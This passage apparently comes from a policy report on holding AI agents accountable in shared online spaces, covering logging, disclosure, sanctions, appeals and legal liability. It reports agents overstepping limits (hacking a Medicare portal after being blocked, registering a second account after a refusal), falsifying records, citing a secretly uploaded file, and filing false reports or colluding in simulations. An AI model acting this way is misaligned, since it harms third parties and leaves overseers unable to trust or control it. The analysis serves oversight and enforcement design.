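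| User's approval | Not requested |
| Result | Account 5521 created |
| Request number | R-90412 |

The user can see that the agent opened an account without asking her. The operator learns that its software allows this, and can search for other agents that registered new accounts after a refusal.

The host's own log already records the time, the new account and the request number. If the operator shares this entry and the one for the first purchase, the host can see that one customer was behind both accounts. An investigator can establish that the site had stated the limit before the agent registered again.

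The log entry doesn't show why the agent acted. The operator could add the agent's chain of thought, but this would reveal more about the user, and an agent's written reasoning may not be reliable evidence of why it acted.

### Records that are hard to alter and easy to join

An operator whose agent has caused harm may be tempted to edit the log. Agents can also falsify records, as some did during the Hugging Face breach, so they should not control the software that writes the log.

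A common safeguard is to link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Suppose entry 42 records the registration and entry 43 records the purchase that followed. If somebody changes entry 42 to show that the user approved the registration, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 43. To hide the change, they must also rewrite entry 43 and every entry after it.

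An operator that controls the whole log could do this in seconds. It therefore needs to regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as an auditor. If the auditor received the hash of entry 43 at 12:10, any later change to entry 42 would be detectable. The auditor wouldn't need to see the log until there was a dispute. This method can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that the software failed to record something.

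The agent sends the request number with its request, and the operator and the host both store it so they can join their records. Without it, they would have to match entries by time and network address, which is unreliable when thousands of a cloud operator's customers share the same addresses. If the agent also signs the request, the host can keep the signature as evidence that the request came from someone with the operator's key.

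A case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows why joined records are useful. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model had used Python to answer a query about lake sizes. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded a file to the internet to cite, and didn't tell the user. Because the upload would have looked ordinary to the website's operators and the citation looked ordinary to the user, only someone with both records could easily tell that the model was citing itself.

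A host's records can also reveal what an operator hasn't disclosed. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and used its edit history to rebuild deleted pages (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI opened the site, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff probably knew about the posts. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

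### Who could have seen the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It then read internal files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents released to the Australian parliament.

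OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but its accounts differ on what else the agent obtained. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the company reported no evidence of access to credentials. Its later public statement lists credentials among what the agent retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agency could check such claims against its own logs, and on 18 September its staff were still comparing those logs with OpenAI's notice.

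| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Real-time monitoring by OpenAI or the agency |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| Until the agency read the email on 11 September | Almost 36 hours | A contact point that staff check constantly |
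| Until the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September | Four days | Log extracts attached to the email |

During the first delay, OpenAI had the evidence but hadn't looked at it. It found the breach after the Hugging Face attack, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A real-time monitor could have stopped a research agent as soon as it ran commands on someone else's server. The breach involved the kind of clear limit that monitors handle well, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

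Services Australia might also have noticed the agent in its portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks had been telling the agent "no". He wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder itself. Services Australia could have used an identifier to find out whose agent was in the portal, but only once somebody was looking.

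More visibility into the agent would have done little to shorten the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Better logs might have helped the company establish those facts sooner, but a disclosure deadline would address the delay more directly.

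OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, but it might not have helped the agency, which needed a private warning about a hole in its server. The framework's targets are for telling the public. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The framework sets no timetable for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

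The other delays were on the agency's side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency had a security centre that worked around the clock. The company offered to provide supporting evidence, but if it had attached the times and contents of the agent's requests, staff could have searched their logs as soon as they read the email. Staff took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

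### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent's developer monitors it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

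Ten agents let users see a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six more showed summarised reasoning without the detailed actions. Twelve agents either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A detailed trace helps a host only if the user or operator shares it.

The index relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and on correspondence with developers, and its researchers did not test the agents. Some companies may therefore have monitored their agents without saying so. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four provided substantive comments.

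Disclosure by one company may also cover only part of an agent. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves, so neither alone could give a full account of an agent.

### Quarterly deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish a model deployment card, a report on how their models behave in actual use. Existing reports rely mostly on tests before release, which can miss rare behaviour.

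One part of the card would cover use outside the company, with figures on misuse, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and how often agents cheat or oversell. The other would cover use inside the company, including how often agents try to escape their restrictions or collude, and how many employees can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers could publish a card after each financial quarter and reserve some of the data for auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think this needn't be onerous, since developers already have most of the data. They hope that once one company publishes a card, others will feel pressure to follow.

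These cards could show how common a problem is by giving a rate, such as escape attempts per million runs. When OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour in September, it warned that they were individual instances and didn't reflect how often such behaviour occurred. It also admitted that it had often waited until it could collate several cases. A quarterly card would limit that wait.

The rate would depend on how hard the company looked. If two companies each have 100 escape attempts in a quarter, and one catches 90 while the other catches 20, the more careful company would appear more than four times worse. A card should therefore also explain how the company searched and how much it checked.

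A card is also too slow for reporting individual incidents. A card for April to June would have left out the Medicare breach, because OpenAI hadn't found it yet. The next card would have come out after Services Australia had taken the portal offline.

### Who should hold and read the records

If an agent handles someone's shopping, email and medical appointments, a company or government with access to its log could track all three through it. Chan and colleagues warn that this may be easier than watching people directly. Making cloud companies monitor agents would concentrate surveillance further, because a few companies dominate the cloud market. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, such as in financial trading.

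An agent's logs can contain trade secrets. A rival could learn from a retailer's logs which suppliers the agent had approached and how much the retailer was willing to pay. But if the company under investigation controls the logs, it can limit what outsiders examine. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

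Tiered access would give each reader only what they need. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how many records someone can see and how detailed they are, from totals to records that name the user. A regulator studying how many agents buy tickets needs only totals, whereas a court deciding who opened a particular account needs a name and a few entries. An independent adjudicator could approve requests for names. American financial market regulators already do something similar, collecting identifying details only from traders above a certain size.

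Another option is to put activity logs in escrow with a neutral third party, as Hadfield and colleagues propose for identity and profile data. This would make it harder for an operator to withhold evidence, but would also give thieves a valuable target.

Getting data released through legal proceedings can also be slow, and Services Australia couldn't have waited for a court while its server was exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to give a host prompt access to records of what an agent did on the host's site, and keep the user's instructions and records of the agent's other visits in escrow. The host would learn little more about the user, because it has already received the agent's requests.

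Neither tiered access nor escrow solves the problem of having more data than anyone can read. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations so far and expects the review to take months.

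Investigators don't need to read every log, but they need to know which ones to check. They know to check the flight recorder after a plane crash, whereas nobody knew that the Medicare breach had happened. Real-time monitoring can point people to the right log if it doesn't raise too many false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one run in 100,000 would still produce 10,000 false alarms per billion runs.

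## Enforcement inside a shared space

To enforce a norm, a host has to detect violations, for example through a log or a monitor, and impose consequences for them. A ticket site gives nobody a reason to follow its rules if it spots every duplicate account but never cancels a ticket, or if it closes accounts at random.

### What a sanction can achieve

A host may use a sanction to deter the people behind an agent, change the agent's behavior, or remove the agent. A measure that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the others.

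Deterrence works on someone who knows they could lose something. If a ticket site fines a user whose agent opened a second account, she will probably check the agent's settings before the next sale, even though she never asked for that account. An operator that risks losing access for all its customers has a reason to change its software.

Changing the agent's behaviour is harder, because a sanction doesn't alter the underlying model. Unless the developer retrains the model, a warning affects the agent only if it appears in the text the agent is working from. An agent that starts a new session may have no record of an earlier penalty. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents could see only their last five rounds, and a list of banned agents was the only lasting sign that the host had punished anyone. A host can repeat the warning whenever the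 account returns, and an operator can add it to the agent's stored instructions.

Removal works whatever the agent remembers or wants, but only for as long as the agent stays out.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters somebody who weighs costs and benefits if:

gain from the violation < probability of detection × cost of the sanction

Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 20 and the host catches one violation in ten. To deter violations, the sanction must exceed 200, because a 10% chance of losing 200 offsets a gain of only 20. The value of anything the host takes back, such as cancelled tickets, counts towards the sanction.

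The sanction in this formula is what the violator loses, which may be far less than the host intends. Suppose the host closes the account, but a new one costs 1 and the old one had no reputation worth keeping. The violator then loses only 1, so the expected penalty is 0.10 against a gain of 20. Even perfect detection would not deter the violator, who could pay 1 each time and keep the other 19. If the old account had earned its owner early access to concerts worth 250, closing it would be a deterrent, because the expected penalty would exceed the gain.

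In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) use this condition to design penalties for language-model agents in a simulated market. They point out that the agents don't need to care about the rules, as long as they respond to profits and losses. It is reasonable to assume that most operators respond this way, but only experiments can show whether the agents do.

### Cheap identities

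The problem of fresh accounts long predates AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled it as a game in a large online group whose members meet in random pairs. Each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's past actions, but a player can take a new name for free.

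If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When players can change names freely, a cheater avoids punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The whole group could threaten to stop cooperating whenever anybody cheats, but in a large group somebody will cheat or press the wrong key in almost every round.

A more durable arrangement is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, which newcomers tolerate until they have a record of their own. Anyone who takes a new name has to go through these "dues" again, so nobody wants to keep changing names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the dues reduce the group's payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation.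 If a fifth are replaced, the reduction is about 11%.

On real sites, newcomers face milder disadvantages. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping but shipped to established buyers at once. A ticket site could similarly exclude new accounts from the most popular sales. This would also disadvantage honest newcomers, including small operators whose agents no host has seen before.

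Dues that consist only of waiting may work poorly against agents. Waiting six months is a nuisance for a person, but an operator can open 500 accounts and leave them until they count as established. To deter this, dues have to include something that the operator must supply separately for each account.

An entry fee can deter cheating, but a fee high enough to deter rich users may keep out poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth about 10 to each of them. A poor player minds losing money 100 times as much as a wealthy one. A fee that outweighs the 1 a wealthy player gains by cheating would therefore feel like a loss of more than 100 to a poor player, who would not pay it to gain 10.

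They also mention a bond, which a user forfeits if an authority decides the user has misbehaved. They preferred fees because the internet often had no authority that people trusted. A shared space normally has a host that can make such decisions, so a bond seems better there. Honest users eventually get their money back, though people with no money to spare still can't join.

They favoured an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given site or group of sites. An intermediary issues it without learning which identifier belongs to whom. The user creates a pseudonym and disguises it mathematically before sending it. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't asked before and signs the disguised version. The user removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a pseudonym the intermediary has never seen.

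A similar idea now applies to agents with personhood credentials such as World ID, so a ban on one of a person's agents can cover the rest. Friedman and Resnick would still let people join under ordinary names, but other users would have good reason to distrust those who did.

### False reports as a weapon

A host also has to find violations, and a busy site can't watch everyone. Many sites rely on users to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when the users are competing agents, in three simulated environments:

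| Environment | What the agents do | How they earn rewards | Where the norms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write posts advertising a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a paired rival | Winning a vote among five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Take fish from a shared lake, where stocks can collapse | Number of fish caught | A United Nations code for fisheries |

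Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting with eight random seeds. Half the agents were good and half were bad. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing.

The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing. They trained the good agents in those runs similarly, on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, hinted that the agents could misuse the reporting system, or explicitly told them to misuse it.

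At first, any report removed its target. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports, though nobody had trained them to do this, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent wrote that it was reporting the seller of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened rivals or asked other agents to report somebody.

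In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign of strategy. An advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fisher benefits most from the removal of whoever is emptying the lake. Accurate reporting may also have been easier there because every agent could see the others' catches. But agents told to win at all costs could see the catches too, and they filed so many false reports that the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

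The misuse also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its frequency didn't change noticeably with the number of agents.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what a report should lead to:

1. **Naive** removes every agent that another agent reports.
2. **Checked** has a small language model compare the target's recent actions with the norms, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. Every report costs a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.
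3. **Backfire** also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. This discourages false reports, but an honest agent can lose its place over a single mistake, or because the checking model was wrong.
4. **RepVote** gives every agent a reputation for accurate reporting, and gives less weight to reports from agents with a poor one.
5. **EscRepVote** does the same, but lowers the reputation by a larger amount for each further false report.

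RepVote calculates an agent's reputation as follows:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + false reports)

Every agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one. When an agent reports another, RepVote adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the checking model examines the target. RepVote then updates the reputation of every agent that reported the target and resets the suspicion score. One report from a newcomer triggers a check, while agents with a reputation of 1/3 need to file two.

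An agent can exploit this formula by mixing honest reports with false ones. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation stays at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote prevents this by counting the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
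|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| 1 false | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| 4 valid, 2 false | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 | 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375 |
| 40 valid, 20 false | 42 ÷ 63 = 0.67 | 42 ÷ 673 = 0.06 |

The last two rows have the same proportion of false reports, so RepVote treats them alike. Under EscRepVote, the 20 false reports count as 630, and the agent's reports have almost no weight left. An agent that files 300 reports can still end with its starting reputation if 100 of them are false under RepVote, but only if no more than nine are false under EscRepVote.

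The escalation eventually lowers the reputation of honest reporters too. An agent that is wrong once in 20 reports has a reputation of 0.54 after 200 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. By then it has been far more useful to the host than a newcomer, yet a newcomer's report counts more than three times as much. The simulations were too short for this to matter much. A host that used EscRepVote for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

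Researchers were giving reporters reputations long before language models. In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2011) showed that clients who keep returning to an online market can benefit from reporting honestly, and derived an upper limit on the share of false reports. Their result relies on clients expecting to return, and an agent started for one errand may not expect to.

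### How the mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing agents that followed the norms. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than chance. Pairing each of the three environments with each of the four kinds of bad agent gave 12 settings.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
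| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, but only when prompts encouraged the bad agents to misuse reports, since each false report could then get its author removed. Backfire's lowest result, 0.72, was in the chatbot environment with agents trained on bad data, where it did worse than chance. A host that doesn't know what kind of agents to expect would be safer with EscRepVote, which also did less checking than Checked in eight settings.

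Small differences between these scores mean little. When the researchers reran EscRepVote with four seeds to test other penalty sizes, it scored 3.40 in one social media setting, compared with 2.76 in the main results. The labels for good and bad conduct also came from a language model, which agreed with a more expensive model on 81–89% of agents.

The simulations leave out two problems that a real host would face. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a clever adversary might attack the checking model, for example by writing posts designed to mislead it. The simulations also didn't let removed agents return. On a site with free accounts, a reporter whose reputation had fallen to 0.06 could register again and start at 0.67, so EscRepVote works only if creating a new identity takes money or effort.

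The scores measure whether each mechanism removed the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

### Whether agents respond to sanctions

Experiments on this question mostly use a public goods game. In the usual version, each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and every player gets an equal share. The group does best if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. When human players can spend tokens to punish one another, they typically contribute much more.

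Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the sanctioning group more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier study. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed only 5.4.

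The cooperative models hardly punished anyone. People in the earlier study punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. Rewards waste less because they only move a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But it is hard to attribute the cooperation to sanctions when the agents used them so little. Cooperative models may instead prefer the group with more options. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

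Teo (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* by running a similar game with and without punishment. He used six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. In the human studies he cites, punishment raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

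This may be partly because the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, those who contributed more received more punishment. The largest model did target low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly. Teo's paper is a working draft about small, older models, so it is weak evidence about the best current agents. Still, it gives hosts good reason to test a sanction on agents before assuming it will work as it does on people.

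Agents may also be reluctant to suggest punishing one another. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should adopt. They proposed many penalties, all to be administered by the simulation's software or an overseer. They never proposed that an agent pay to punish another.

The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used an overseer of this kind. Two agents ran firms that could each sell two products. They could avoid competing by taking one product each, as firms in an illegal cartel might. A written ban in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. The researchers then added software that watched the market and imposed growing penalties, which cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition.

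This is the best evidence here that sanctions can change what agents do while they remain in a shared space. The agents received a notice every round with their status, the penalties they faced and how to recover, so they didn't need to remember earlier warnings. Predictable penalties from software may also be easier to respond to than erratic ones from other agents, although the games and models differ too much from Teo's to be sure. The researchers measured collusion by how the firms divided the products, which is close to what the software checked for, so the agents might have avoided competing in other ways that the measure missed.

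### Graduated sanctions

Agents in that market began in good standing and, if signs of collusion continued, received a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension. Warnings and suspensions expired after a while, and an agent could work its way back from a fine through good conduct.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a way back from a penalty gives violators a reason to comply rather than hide. A user suspended for two weeks may prefer to wait and keep the old account's history, whereas a permanently banned user has nothing left to lose on that site and an obvious reason to open a new account. The researchers didn't compare their gradual penalties with an immediate ban, so the experiment supports enforcement in general more than it supports making penalties gradual.

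Ye and Steinhardt suggest that hosts could slow an agent down or suspend it temporarily when the evidence is ambiguous. These measures do less damage if the host is wrong, but they also deter violators less.

A mild first penalty is a poor deterrent if every account gets one. Suppose a ticket site only warns first offenders. A reseller with 500 accounts can break the limit 500 times before facing anything worse than a warning. The site therefore needs to count offences across all the accounts it can link to the same principal.

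Counting offences by operator would be unfair to large firms. An operator with a million customers may reach its third offence within minutes, even if its agents behave better than most. A host could instead look at offences per thousand visits and how quickly the operator fixes a problem. The operator also needs to receive the warnings, because the agent's session may have ended before anyone sends one.

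Some acts are too harmful for just a warning. An agent that starts running commands on a host's server should lose access immediately, and the host can decide later whether to restore it.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

When a host bans an agent, it often penalizes the agent's user too. If the agent works in the user's own browser, the host may be able to exclude it only by closing the user's account. The user could then lose store credit, receipts and prepaid tickets. A disabled user who depends on the agent may lose access to the service altogether.

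Banning an operator also locks out customers who did nothing wrong, as it would with Ezra, the assistant who served four clients. Where possible, the host should block only the offending users' agents and still let those users log in by hand. If a malicious web page hijacked an agent, it makes more sense to suspend the agent until the operator fixes the weakness than to punish its user.

Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a penalty deters only to the extent that breaking the rule makes it more likely. Suppose the host punishes 10% of violators but also 2% of people who comply. Breaking the rule then adds only eight percentage points to the risk, so the penalty has to exceed 250, rather than 200, to outweigh a gain of 20. At that level, someone who always complies faces an expected loss of about 5. If a host removes good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, as Naive did in two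 environments, even a huge penalty gives agents little reason to comply.

Appeals can therefore make enforcement more effective as well as fairer. If they overturn three-quarters of the wrongful penalties and a tenth of the deserved ones, the host ends up punishing 9% of violators and 0.5% of everyone else. A sanction of about 235 is then enough, and the expected loss for someone who complies falls from 5 to about 1.20.

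To appeal, a user needs to know which rule the host applied and what evidence it had. That evidence might include the times and numbers of the requests, which the operator can compare with its own log. The host can usually disclose this information without naming whoever filed the report, which protects honest reporters from retaliation. Someone other than the original decision-maker should review the case. If a small language model made the first decision, the same model would probably repeat its mistake when asked again.

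Agents can also write appeals with almost no effort. If a reseller's agents file 1,000 appeals and each takes ten minutes to review, staff will spend about 167 hours on them. The host could ask the account holder to confirm each appeal in person, or take a small deposit and return it if the appeal succeeds. A deposit would again be hardest on people with little money, so confirmation seems the better first step.

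An appeal also has to finish while the decision still matters. If a ticket site cancels an order two days before a concert and resells the seats at once, it can offer only a refund if the cancellation was wrong. It could instead hold the seats until the morning of the concert and offer them to the next people in the queue if the appeal fails.

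## Legal responsibility for what an agent does

A host can cancel an order or close an account, but usually only a court can make somebody compensate a victim. Whether the victim gets any money depends on who caused the harm, who is legally liable for it, and who can pay. An agent can cause harm, but it isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so it can't be liable or pay. A start-up may be liable but have no money, while a rich developer may have contributed to the harm without breaching any legal duty.

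### The extra tickets

When the agent opened a second account to buy two more concert tickets, it broke the site's limit and took seats from two people in the queue. The site has a contract with the user, so it can cancel the extra order and perhaps close her account. She could reply that she never authorised a second account.

The user may not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada ran that chatbot, whereas this user only used an agent that someone else operated. If she loses her account, she may have a claim against that operator, depending on the terms she accepted.

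The people who lost their seats have almost no claim against anyone. Negligence, strict liability and product liability mostly cover injury and property damage, and courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial loss. The developer is therefore unlikely to be liable. The site could owe the user a refund or damages if it cancelled all four tickets without a contractual right to do so.

### The missed scan

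Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to find the earliest private appointment for a medical scan. The hospital's booking page doesn't help, so the agent exploits a weakness in the server, runs commands on it and deletes part of the appointment list. Another patient misses an urgent scan and becomes permanently disabled. Her claim is worth £3 million. The operator is a start-up with £200,000, and the developer is a large AI company.

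All four parties contributed. The user made the request, the operator let the agent run commands, the developer trained the model, and the hospital (the host) left a security flaw in its server.

**Agency law.** Employers are usually liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires two persons who both agree to the relationship, so it doesn't cover software. A court could still reason by analogy. The operator most resembles an employer, because it runs the agent and can restrict it. The user is more like a courier's customer, who normally isn't liable if the courier crashes. The developer only supplied the model, and the hospital had no control over the agent.

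The operator's best defence is that breaking into a server has nothing to do with finding an appointment. Courts in California, for example, ask whether an employee's act was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to make the employer pay. This defence is stronger the harder the break-in was to predict.

A company can itself be a legal agent. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court let a claim proceed that a seller of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. A patient might argue that the operator acted as the user's agent, but she would normally have to show that the user controlled how the operator did its work.

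**Negligence.** A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a party should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose the operator could have prevented the break-in with a monitor costing £50,000 a year. If the yearly chance of a £3 million loss was 1 in 100, the expected loss was £30,000 a year, and the operator could reasonably do without the monitor. If the chance was 1 in 20, the expected loss was £150,000, and the operator should have bought one. When nobody can estimate the probability, the operator can argue that it was low.

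The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in the explosion that followed. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship caught fire in Sydney Harbour and damaged a wharf. The ship's charterers should have expected the oil to dirty the wharf, but they were not liable for the fire because the court found that they couldn't reasonably have known the oil would burn on water.

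Blycha and colleagues rely on the reasoning in *Hughes*. They argue that published incidents have made unauthorised acts by agents a known kind of harm, so a company that deploys an agent can't excuse itself by saying the particular act was unpredictable.

This argument is strong when the harm is damage to a server. It is less certain when the harm is the patient's injury, because the result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the court asks whether it was foreseeable that an agent might damage somebody's computer system, anyone who had read about the Hugging Face breach could have foreseen it. The operator has a better chance of avoiding liability if the court asks whether it was foreseeable that a booking agent might disable a stranger.

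The user would probably not be liable either, since she had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer's liability would depend heavily on what it had found in testing and whether it had warned operators. The hospital may be the easiest party to sue because it owes its patients a duty of care and could have fixed the server.

**Strict liability** makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful. This seems to solve the problem of unpredictability, but the existing rules are narrow. One influential American version covers only uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. An operator could argue that booking appointments creates no such risk, and that using agents is not uncommon because millions of people do it. The rule fits the other three parties no better.

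A legislature could write a broader rule that made operators pay for unauthorised intrusions by their agents. Liability would give operators, who earn money from their agents and can restrict them, a reason to investigate risks they might otherwise prefer not to know about. The legislature would have to define "operator", because a rule that covered everyone who sends an agent could bankrupt a user who had only asked about an appointment.

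**Product liability.** The patient could sue the operator for selling a defective agent and the developer for supplying a defective component. This claim doesn't fit the user, who sold nothing, or the hospital, which didn't make the agent. Courts in the United States haven't settled whether AI software is a product. Florida is testing this in its lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, where two of the ten counts are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. That case concerns a chatbot, so it may not settle the question for agents.

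A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive doesn't cover free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent may have no manufacturer to sue.

Product liability can also depend on what was foreseeable. In many American states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The EU directive generally exempts a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could argue that no test would have revealed this particular break-in. The patient could answer that everyone knew agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and that the developer should have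 designed for that risk.

If only the operator is liable, the patient can recover at most £200,000, or about 7% of her loss. If the developer or the hospital is also liable, in some legal systems she could collect the full amount from whichever liable party can pay.

### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon have to consider how foreseeable a real agent's behaviour was. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

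One of METR's investigators, by contrast, had called the attack surprising. Both descriptions could be right, since OpenAI knew about its agents' earlier message boards but may not have expected the agents to attack another company.

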